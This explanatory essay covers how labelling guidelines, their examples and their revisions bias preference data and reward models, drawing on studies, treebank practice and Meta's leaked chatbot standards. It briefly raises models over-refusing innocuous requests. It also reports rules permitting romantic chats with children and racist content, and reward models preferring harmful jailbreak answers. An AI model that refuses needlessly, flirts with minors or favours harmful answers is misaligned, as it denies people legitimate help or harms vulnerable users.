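The examples in a guideline can influence the data in ways the guideline's writers never considered. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for language models. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. For each set of instructions, the paper identified the most common word pattern in the examples, such as "how long did" or "what is the name". On average, 72.7% of the examples followed that pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote.

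For one task about the duration of events, all three examples asked "how long", as did 87.6% of the resulting questions. Some of that repetition would have happened without the examples, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues ran a small test in which ten graduate students wrote questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. On another task, "what is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without.

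Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, using seven of the datasets. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. Much of that gap came from one numerical reasoning dataset, where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Without that dataset, the averages are about 52.6 and 44.0.

After training on all the questions, the smaller models averaged 56.4 and 52.4, and the larger ones averaged 54.8 and 53.4. A benchmark dominated by one pattern can therefore make a model look better at the task than it is, though more varied training data and larger models reduced the problem considerably.

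*Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Hansen and Søgaard, 2021) uses the term guideline bias for the unintended effects of a guideline's wording and examples. The paper examines conversations in which a person played a digital assistant and discussed films with a user. Of the 324 words in the assistants' guideline, 20 were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in their opening turn in 72% of conversations, and when they did, users used it in 58% of their first replies.

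Hansen and Søgaard trained BERT, then a widely used language model, to recognise statements of preference in these conversations. It scored 79.1 on the original test sentences. Replacing "like" with "love" barely changed the score, but replacing it with "am out of this world passionate about" lowered the score to 73.8. On 211 sentences from Reddit discussions, the model scored 65.9.

They also trained the model on data in which they had replaced some uses of "like" with other expressions. This raised the score on the "passionate" sentences to 78.2, recovering most of the loss, but raised the Reddit score only to 67.5. The guideline's emphasis on "like" therefore explains most of the drop on the "passionate" sentences, but apparently only a small part of the drop on Reddit comments, which differ from spoken conversations in many other ways.

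Even the order of instructions can matter. Two guidelines used to create a dataset of conversations about booking cinema tickets listed the same details in different orders. When the guideline put the film's title before the city, the title came first in 75% of the conversations, compared with 57% under the other guideline.

In both studies, people wrote text after reading the instructions. Preference raters usually choose between responses instead of writing them. They seem likely to favour whichever response looks more like the guideline's examples, but neither study tested this. A model that overuses "like" does no harm, but a similar effect could cause a value error. For instance, if all the examples of harmless responses are refusals, raters may learn to favour refusing even when a careful answer would be safe.

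### Meta's standards for chatbots

A company can also write clear rules for training chatbots and later disown them. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters report on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist.

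The document permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed false content if it carried a disclaimer. It banned hate speech but made an exception that let Meta's assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. An auditor could have found the contradiction by comparing the document with those policies.

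Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and the company had no comment on the example about race. That exception also seems inconsistent with Meta's rules for its users, which prohibit unsupported comparisons of groups' inherent intellectual capacity. The chatbot could apparently write something that a user could not post. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argued that producing such material is a different matter from letting someone else post it, so one would expect the stricter rule to apply to the chatbot.

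Meta later added further protections for teenagers, which another spokesperson called "interim changes" while admitting that earlier guidelines had been inadequate (The Decoder, 2025). Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes revised guidelines, reportedly used by contractors, that explicitly bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one.

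The original document is strong evidence of what Meta told people to accept, but much weaker evidence about the trained models. Reuters didn't report how many labels, if any, contractors made under these clauses, and it didn't compare models trained with and without them. Other news organisations had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. This behaviour is consistent with the document, but the chatbots could have picked it up from their original training data or from instructions to play a character.

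The document also stated that its standards didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" responses. If a guideline accepts both a romantic reply to a child and a neutral one, it gives a contractor comparing them no reason to choose the romantic reply. But it also removes a reason to reject it, so the contractor might choose whichever reply seems warmer or more engaging. The permission could do harm in that way, though there is no public evidence that it did.

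### When a crude rule is defensible

Facebook wrote precise rules because vague ones had failed. In 2008 its rulebook was a single page, which ended by telling reviewers to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who was then reviewing about 15,000 photos a day, found this too loose, and by the time he left in 2013 he had overseen a rulebook of 15,000 words. The company was making many millions of decisions a day, and reviewers had only seconds for each post, which was enough time to check a list of traits but not to research the history of prejudice in another country.

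Precise rules also let a supervisor check whether a reviewer decided correctly. Angwin and Grassegger report that Facebook said it audited every reviewer's work weekly. Consistency can also matter to the public. In its 2019 notes, Facebook wrote that many critics of its decisions on comments such as "men are trash" objected more to inconsistent enforcement than to where it drew the line. This is the company's own account of its critics, but it is plausible.

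However, a crude rule doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 decisions that readers had disputed. Facebook admitted that its reviewers were wrong in 22 cases and defended 19. These figures don't give an overall error rate because they cover only disputed decisions. Some of the mistakes were basic. Reviewers removed one post wishing death on Muslims and left up another, although the rules clearly prohibited both.

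A crude rule is easiest to justify when decisions must be fast, a subtler rule would cause more mistakes, and people can get mistakes reversed. Facebook didn't meet the last condition in 2017, because users generally couldn't appeal the deletion of a single post.

The case for a crude clause is weaker in preference training, where the pattern of mistakes can matter more than the number. Suppose a crude clause produces wrong labels on 5% of pairs, all about one topic, while raters using their own judgement get 10% wrong, spread evenly across topics. A moderator might reasonably choose the crude clause because it causes half as many mistakes. But a reward model fitted to the raters' judgements would still favour the right response on every topic, with a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Under the crude clause, every label on the affected topic is wrong, so a reward model that can recognise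 the topic will learn to favour the wrong response there.

Speed also matters less. InstructGPT's reward model needed far fewer rankings in total than the number of decisions Facebook made in a day, and AI raters can read a long clause quickly. The best remaining argument for a simple, explicit rule is that other people can check it. Angwin and Grassegger could expose the fault in Facebook's subset test because anyone can apply it to Black children and see the result, which would be impossible with an instruction to take down whatever feels uncomfortable.

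## Revised guidelines and mixed labels

When ProPublica exposed the gap in Facebook's protected categories, Facebook could add age to the list and apply the new rule to the next post. A developer who corrects a clause in a preference guideline has more to do, because the labels that raters made under the old clause are still in the dataset, and the reward model learns from them just as it does from the new ones. Few datasets record which version of the guideline a rater used, so a revision that fixes a fault can also leave a mixture of labels that follows neither version.

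### When the retired rule still wins

Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer thorough answers. The developer later decides that this rewards padding and tells them to prefer direct answers instead. On pairs with a long response A and a short response B, 90% of raters chose A under the old version and 10% choose it under the new one. When training starts, 60% of the labels on such pairs come from the old version and 40% from the new one. The pooled share for A is

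0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, in A's favour. The new labels alone would have given a gap of about 2.2 in B's favour. The developer has fixed the rule and paid for new labels, but the reward model still scores the padded answer slightly higher.

Outweighing the old labels takes many new ones. If there are 6,000 old labels and 4,000 new ones, adding 2,000 new labels would only bring the gap to zero, and getting A's share down to 20% would take a total of 38,000 additional labels. Deleting the 6,000 old labels would reduce it to 10% without any new labels, but the developer has to know which ones they are. Deleting everything older than the revision would also remove good labels on pairs that the clause never affected.

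The mixture can also mislead an auditor who checks agreement. Two raters using the same version agree on 82% of these pairs, but two labels drawn at random from the pool agree only about 51% of the time. Without version records, the auditor could easily conclude that the raters were guessing or that the clause was ambiguous, and the developer might then rewrite a clause that already works.

This arithmetic assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the old pairs from the new ones. If the old pairs are mostly about cooking and the new ones mostly about medicine, the model may learn the retired rule for cooking and the current one for medicine.

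### How treebank projects keep track

Treebank projects often revise their guidelines, and some document the changes thoroughly. The University of Pennsylvania's *Changes to earlier annotation guidelines* covers its collections of historical English. For several changes, it shows the old and new annotations side by side, in columns headed "Superseded" and "Current". For instance, "gentleman" used to have a compound tag for an adjective plus a noun, and is now tagged as a noun. The document also lists tags that the editors deliberately kept, such as the compound tag for "another", which they could have simplified only by splitting the word.

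Some entries include the reason for a change. The editors concede that their new treatment of phrases that move out of a noun phrase is "not necessarily correct", but they chose it partly because annotators can apply it more consistently. Readers who care more about correctness than consistency therefore know which annotations to distrust.

Santorini's *Annotation manual for the Penn Parsed Corpora of Historical English* (2022) lists the 2004 and 2016 versions it replaces and the corpora it applies to. Abend, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *UCCA's Foundational Layer*, give a version number and an exact date for their guidelines for UCCA, a scheme for annotating meaning. Kroch, Santorini and colleagues' *Penn Parsed Corpora of Historical English Second Release* (2025) corrects errors and inconsistencies in the 2020 release and includes updated guidelines.

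Universal Dependencies, a project to annotate the grammar of many languages consistently, made a larger revision. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's move from version 1 of its guidelines to version 2. The first digit of every release number is the guideline version, so anyone who downloads release 2.5 knows that its treebanks are meant to follow version 2.

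Some of the changes were easy to apply to existing treebanks. For example, a program can change the object label from "dobj" to "obj" by find and replace. Splitting the label "nmod" required more information. Version 1 used "nmod" for phrases like "in the garden", whether they modified a noun or a verb. Version 2 keeps it for those that modify nouns and introduces "obl" for those that modify verbs. Under TurkuNLP's *Specification of v1-to-v2 conversion and validation*, a program changes the label when the phrase clearly depends on something other than a noun, and flags the remaining cases for a person to inspect. The documentation for one conversion program, Popel's *udapi.block.ud.convert1to2 module*, warns that it makes only some of the changes and that users should check the output.

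Preference labels are much harder to convert than treebank annotations. A treebank stores the structure of each sentence, so a program can look up what a phrase modifies, but a preference label records only which response the rater chose. The developer who stopped rewarding thoroughness needs someone to rejudge the pairs where the longer response won. Simply reversing all those labels would introduce errors, because some raters will have chosen the longer response for its accuracy.

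Guidelines can also change in smaller ways under the same version number. Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, compared releases 2.6 to 2.11 of the two largest English treebanks in Universal Dependencies. All six releases come under version 2 of the guidelines, but the maintainers kept clarifying the rules and correcting the annotation. In release 2.7, for example, one treebank began to split contractions such as "don't", which changed about 2% of its tokenization. In release 2.8, both treebanks stopped tagging every word in a proper name as a proper noun, so "Glowing" in "the Glowing Sea" was retagged as a verb.

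### What mixing costs a parser

The clearest measurement of the damage comes from parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. In *Training Parsers on Incompatible Treebanks*, Johansson (2013) automatically converted Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank into two styles of annotation. Both styles link each word to the word it depends on, but they often differ on which word that is. He trained one parser on about 20,700 sentences in the first style, another on about 20,800 different sentences in the second, and a third on both sets together. He tested all three on the same 2,416 sentences and scored their parses against each style.

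| Training data | Correct links, first style | Correct links, second style |
|---|---|---|
| First style only | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Second style only | 57.4% | 89.5% |
| Both styles, unmarked | 75.3% | 72.1% |

The third parser had twice as much training data as either of the others but still lost about 17 percentage points on each style. Picking one of the other two parsers at random for each sentence would give similar scores. Subject matter can't explain the loss, because all the text came from the same newspaper. However, Johansson set most of the conversion options to opposite values for the two styles, so his result shows what a drastic revision could do. Two successive versions of a guideline would normally differ far less.

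Zeldes and Schneider's figures give a better idea of ordinary revisions. For each release of their two treebanks, the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM) and the English Web Treebank, they trained a parser on one and tested it on both. Between releases 2.6 and 2.11, the parser trained on GUM improved from 81.8% to 84.3% on the English Web Treebank. A parser trained and tested on the English Web Treebank improved only from 90.2% to 90.9%, so most of the first gain probably came from the two treebanks becoming more alike.

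The evidence in the other direction is weaker. The parser trained on the English Web Treebank gained 0.9 points on GUM, but the one trained on GUM gained 1.6 points there, so GUM may simply have become more consistent. Even in release 2.11, training on both treebanks gave slightly lower scores than training only on the one used for the test. Some of that gap comes from their different genres, and some probably from remaining conflicts, such as different labels for the "3" in "Page 3".

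Training data that lowers a parser's accuracy can raise it instead if the parser is told where each sentence came from. In *Parser Training with Heterogeneous Treebanks*, Stymne, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018) added a learned code for the source treebank to the representation of every word. Across 24 treebanks in nine languages, average accuracy was 81.4% for parsers trained on a single treebank, 82.7% for parsers trained on all the treebanks in a language without the code, and 84.9% with it. On one Finnish treebank, adding the other treebank's sentences reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 70.6% without the code, but raised it to 80.3% with the code.

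These treebanks also differed in genre and sometimes in language variety, so conflicting annotation can't account for all of the gain. Johansson's experiment doesn't have that problem. His best method for keeping the two styles separate raised accuracy from 92.6% to 92.9% on the first style and from 89.5% to 90.7% on the second.

A developer could try the same thing with guideline versions. During training, the reward model would receive each pair along with the guideline version used to label it. The developer would then specify the current version when scoring responses. The model could still learn from the old labels about everything the revision did not change. This seems likely to work, but none of these studies involved preference labels, and the method requires a record of which version each label was made under.

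### Training under one version and testing under another

Differences between guideline versions can also distort an evaluation. Wisniewski and Yvon (2019), in *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, point out that part-of-speech taggers may score badly on some treebanks because the training and test data follow different conventions. A tag that follows the training conventions can then be counted as an error.

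New test labels can appear to change whether one system is significantly better than another. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) found that the Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than the LAPOS tagger on the usual test sections of the Penn Treebank. The difference was no longer significant on OntoNotes, a large subset of the same text that a single experienced annotator had tagged again. The new tags may not be the reason, because Stanford's lead was unreliable even with the original tags. When Gorman and Bedrick divided the original treebank at random into training and test sets, Stanford was significantly better in only one of 20 trials.

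OpenAI deliberately introduced this kind of mismatch when it built InstructGPT. It had raters "prioritize helpfulness to the user as the most important criteria" while labeling the training data, above truthfulness and harmlessness, but had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The instructions in OpenAI's paper are excerpts from the evaluation version. They tell raters to prefer, in most cases, a more truthful and harmless response to a more helpful one. The exception is when one response is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Anyone who checked the training labels against this text would be using the wrong guideline, and would count many labels as mistakes even though the raters had followed the instructions OpenAI gave them.

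Suppose a user asks whether they can break a lease early. One response gives a complete plan but invents a legal right, and the other is less complete but accurate. A training rater who puts helpfulness first may well choose the plan, whereas an evaluator should choose the accurate response. If their priorities lead to different choices on 10% of pairs, a reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would match only 90% of the evaluation labels. Buying more labels under the training instructions wouldn't help, because the model already reproduces the labels those instructions produce.

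OpenAI did not put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training because it was still exploring how to do so, particularly by having the model refuse some requests, and it worried that the model would start to refuse innocuous ones too. It deserves credit for disclosing that its training and evaluation priorities differed. Using the training priorities for the evaluation would have produced better agreement, but it would have hidden any harm those priorities did.

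### Standards that change during grading

A developer may not be able to avoid all this by getting the guideline right before anyone labels anything. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but work out what their criteria are by grading. They call the resulting changes criteria drift.

Their study involved nine software engineers, machine-learning scientists and other practitioners who had built products or company systems with language models. Each started with the same task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The participants used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks on these outputs. EvalGen suggested criteria, which they could edit, asked them to grade outputs as good or bad,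 and then selected the checks that best matched their grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while the researchers took notes and recorded what they said.

Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of drift, each in five of the nine participants. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another wondered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet had only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

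New criteria are usually an improvement, because the grader has noticed a fault that the old ones missed. Reinterpreting existing criteria is more worrying, because the reason for the change may be a bad one. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model produced. If preference raters get used to a model's output in this way, they will gradually come to judge the model by its own habits.

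Raters' standards can also drift when the guidelines don't change. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades. A rater who did this would look reliable in a consistency check, even though their labels no longer matched their judgement. If a rater instead let their standard shift, the labels would be mixed in the same way as after a guideline revision. Version records wouldn't reveal this shift, but having raters label some early pairs again late in the project might.

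Shankar and colleagues doubt that a few more hours would have stabilized the participants' criteria, because the criteria changed in response to the particular outputs people saw, and a new model would produce different ones. They compare the participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they discover common errors. But their study can't settle the question, because it was small and short, and they acknowledge that participants didn't have time for many rounds. The participants were also working out their own criteria, while most preference raters apply someone else's, so the finding applies most directly to the people who write guidelines.

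Developers can get some of the drift out of the way before they hire annotators by labeling a few hundred pairs themselves, revising the guidelines, and then labeling the same pairs again. That won't be enough for a long project, since they often collect new pairs from each new version of the model, and better models make different mistakes.

### The 2026 rewrites

Two of the best-known guidelines changed substantially in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. It replaced a list of standalone principles with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style from its Model Spec. Both companies now want their models to rely more on judgement.

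Neither company appears to have disclosed whether it deleted, relabelled or kept the preference labels made under its earlier texts, and the practice could differ between training stages. The choice matters most where the new text drops or reverses a rule. If OpenAI still trains on labels that raters made under the retired style guidance, its models could go on favouring the old style even though no current clause explains it. Where the new text only gives reasons for an old rule, most of the old labels are probably still right.

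A developer can check whether old labels still fit the revised guidelines by relabelling a random sample of old pairs under the new text and counting how many verdicts change. If only a few change, and they don't cluster around particular clauses, the old labels are safe to keep. If many change, relabelling all the pairs with AI raters is affordable, at less than $1,000 for 100,000 pairs by Lambert's figures. But if the old labels were meant to show what people prefer, AI labels can't replace them, because an AI rater applying a new constitution doesn't provide evidence of human preferences.

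## How guideline faults enter the reward model

Relabelling isn't always worthwhile, because training a reward model can work despite a surprising number of wrong labels if they are scattered at random. Random errors weaken the model's preferences without reversing them. But when annotators make errors by following a faulty clause in the guidelines, those errors all favour the same kind of response, and the reward model learns the clause as part of what makes a response good.

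### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose raters who made no slips would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that slips flip a fraction e of the labels, whatever the responses are like. A label for A can then come about in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and didn't slip, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the rater preferred B and slipped, which has probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives

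share of labels for A = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If p is above one half and e is below one half, this share is also above one half, so the better response still gets most of the labels. When e reaches one half, the labels for every pair split evenly and contain no information.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a true reward gap of 2 means that p is 0.88. With 20% random flips, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.73, and the best-fitting gap is about 0.99. The same calculation gives these learned gaps for other cases:

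| True gap | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Large gaps shrink the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, a response can win at most 80% of its labels against another, so the learned gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But a larger true gap still gives a larger learned gap.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides a check on this arithmetic. Wu swapped labels at random in Anthropic's 2022 dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. Under the formula, small gaps halve at 25% and large gaps sooner, so the smaller model's result fits and the larger model's doesn't. The formula describes a perfect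 fit to unlimited data, which may be why the larger model's gap shrank less than the formula predicts.

Swapping labels hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs in Wu's experiment. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it stayed above 61%. A developer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss this much noise.

Real labeling errors are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. The effect of errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. An ambiguous clause is also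 likely to do most of its damage on close pairs, because raters don't need a guideline to reject a terrible response.

### A faulty clause adds a bonus

Now suppose that nobody slips, but the guideline has a clause that favours some feature f, such as a closing offer of further help. A rater who applies the clause judges as though the offer made a response better by some amount b. If every rater does so, the reward that fits the labels best is

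learned reward = true reward + b, for any response with feature f.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased labeller in much the same way, by adding a fixed direction to the weights of the true reward.

Often only some raters will apply the clause. Suppose half of them do, the clause is worth 2 to those raters, and the two responses are otherwise equal. The raters who apply the clause choose the response with the offer 88% of the time, and the others choose it 50% of the time. Altogether 69% of the labels favour the offer, so the reward model learns a bonus of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80.

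Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this bonus more precise but won't remove the bonus. The 95% margin of error around 0.80 is about ±0.42 with 100 labels on such pairs and about ±0.04 with 10,000.

The harm depends on how close the two responses are in quality. In this example, the two groups' combined choices split evenly when the response without the offer is better by exactly 1. If it is better by less than 1, the reward model will prefer the response with the offer, even though raters who ignored the clause would choose the better response up to 73% of the time.

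A common remedy for noisy labels can make a faulty clause worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that assumes a known flip rate e and replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − e) × loss for the label as given − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e).

This correction converts the observed share of labels into (share − e)/(1 − 2e). If 20% of labels are random flips, it turns 73% into 88% and restores the true gap of 2. But if the developer applies the same correction to the labels about offers of help, which contain no random flips, the share rises from 69% to 82% and the bonus from 0.80 to about 1.5. The correction assumes that noise has hidden part of a real preference, so it strengthens any pattern in the labels, whether or not noise has weakened it.

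Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments with reward models trained on graded preferences. The model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, when a quarter of the training labels were made arbitrary. It scored 0.757 when half were arbitrary and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. Shifting the grades systematically, to imitate badly calibrated raters, made almost no difference, as expected, because a rater who overstates every preference still picks the right response. A systematic error affects the ranking when it depends on something that distinguishes one response from another.

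Such an error could also come from the raters' own condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change what raters prefer. The effect would fade with more labels if each rater's state varied independently around a stable preference, but if all raters worked under the same strain, the shift would survive averaging and enter the reward. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet. Even so, an auditor who finds an unwanted bonus in a reward model still has to show that a guideline clause caused it.

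### Why measured accuracy can look too good

Developers usually check a reward model against labels that they held back from training. Those labels come from the same raters and guideline, so they contain the same systematic errors. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used a simulation to find out how much this distorts the result, because with real data nobody has the true labels to compare with.

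The researchers generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a single feature that helped to predict the label. The five labels were about equally common, and the researchers varied how strongly the feature predicted the label in eight steps. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, producing 200 versions with kappa values from 0 to 1. To calculate kappa for each version, they simulated a second annotator who made the same number of mistakes.

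The simulated annotators either chose wrong labels at random or overused the rarest of the five labels. For each corrupted version of the data, Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on 2,000 items and scored it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels and then against the true ones.

When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than the usual test indicated. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, so they had little effect on its output. It often gave the true label for an item the annotator had mislabeled, and the test counted that as an error.

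When the annotator overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too. The usual test counted their shared mistakes as correct, so the network could look more accurate than it was. If the feature predicted the true label very strongly, this inflated the measured accuracy only when kappa was below about 0.55. If the relationship between feature and label was moderate or strong, the inflation appeared at kappa values between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers commonly tolerate. If it was weak, the inflation could appear even above 0.8. Changing the dataset's size made no marked difference.

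Preference labels can mislead a developer in the same way. In the example of the raters who split over offers of further help, about 60% of the labels will favour the offer even if the response without it is better by 0.5. A reward model that has learned this will choose the offer every time, match 60% of the held-out labels, and be wrong on every pair by the developer's own standard. That agreement rate wouldn't look alarming, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

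Reidsma and Carletta propose a test that uses only the items on which two annotators disagree. If the disagreements are random, the two annotators' labels on those items should be unrelated. If one annotator tends to mark rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other marks both kinds correctly, a relation will appear, given enough examples. A positive result means the disagreements contain a pattern a model could learn. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the test misses some patterns, particularly when few items have two labels.

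The test has to be changed for preference pairs. With only two options, raters who disagree always give opposite labels, so their labels are perfectly related whatever the cause of the disagreement. An auditor can look at what kind of response each rater chose. If two raters disagree at random on 200 pairs, the first rater will choose the longer response in about 100 of them, and rarely in more than 115. If the count is 150, they are almost certainly applying different rules about length, or about something correlated with length. Like any measure of disagreement, this test misses a bad clause that both raters apply.

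Beigman Klebanov and Beigman replied in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), accepting the general point but arguing that ordinary disagreement isn't evenly random either. In their model, annotators agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Hard items tend to resemble each other, so the random labels cluster in parts of the data, where they can lead a classifier to mislabel similar easy items. For one learning method, they had proved that this bias fades as the dataset grows, while for another it could persist at any size. Neither method is much like a modern reward model, so it isn't clear which result applies.

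They recommend testing models only on items where the annotators agree, with an estimate of how many agreements were luck. For example, if two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, which gives a kappa of 0.8 when both labels are equally common, as many as 125 of those agreements could be random guesses that happened to match. Their method improves a test set when the problem is hard items, but not when it is a bad clause that everyone follows.

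### When raters apply different criteria

A reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, but not who labelled the pair, when they did it or how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. They note that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may in effect be labelling for different objectives. Mixing labels made under different versions of the guidelines also creates hidden context.

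They proved that a single reward model fitted to such labels ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. For a reward model, the Borda count of a response is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is compared equally often. It also assumes that the model can give each response any score, with a small penalty on large scores.

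The result follows from how training adjusts the scores. Training raises a response's score when the response wins more comparisons than the score predicts, and lowers it when the response wins fewer. Apart from the small penalty's effect, the adjustments stop when every response's predicted wins match its actual wins. Since all the responses face the same rivals, the one with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

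Flipping preference labels at random with probability e changes every Borda count from B to e + (1 − 2e)B, which keeps the responses in the same order if e is below one half. A guideline clause that some raters apply can change the order, because it gives extra wins only to the responses it favours.

The Borda count also ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college applications and learns from its users' preferences. Most users are from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, but a minority need that information badly. Each comparison counts as one vote, so the reward model learns to leave the grants out, even though including them would do more good on average. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the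 average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to direct preference optimization. In one of its examples, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. The first group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. On average, long and short summaries are each worth about 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries rank first because they win about 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. The same could happen if a guideline asked for "good summaries" and raters had to guess the length, though the margin in this example is tiny.

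The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer includes. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, increasing one response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others, even with unlimited data. An auditor comparing two versions of a guideline should therefore have raters label the same responses under both. Otherwise, the reward models might differ because of the responses and not the guideline's wording.

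Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixed criteria, using the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer), with one safe and one harmful response in each pair.

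| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had learned most of what the raters considered helpful, but it still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Its input did not show which question the raters had been answering, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous request could outscore a refusal.

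As a remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters' verdicts depend on something missing from the model's input. In one version, the visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. A second version scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks when they used its average scores, and on 13.4% when they used the bottom end of each range. Its agreement with raters on helpfulness was 66.2% in both cases.

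An auditor could use a low figure of this kind as a warning even if nobody recorded which criterion each rater used. The figure wouldn't identify the cause, since raters who understand the guideline but have different values would also lower it.

### Experiments on how raters label

If guidelines matter this much, changing them should produce measurably different models. Three recent studies bear on this, and at first sight they disagree.

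*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides evidence for detailed guidance. Its developers had the same annotators label three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then added each set to the training data of an existing reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also saw a description of the task, the qualities a user would want and a short guideline written for that pair, and 74.2 under the full protocol.

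The full protocol also let annotators use search engines and AI assistants, and required a search when a task involved checking facts, so much of the last improvement could come from these tools. The effect of the written guidance alone is 0.7 points (71.4 to 72.1), only slightly more than the 0.6 points by which the three sets differed before the experiment. The result is encouraging for developers who want to give annotators more help, but weak evidence about the wording of guidelines.

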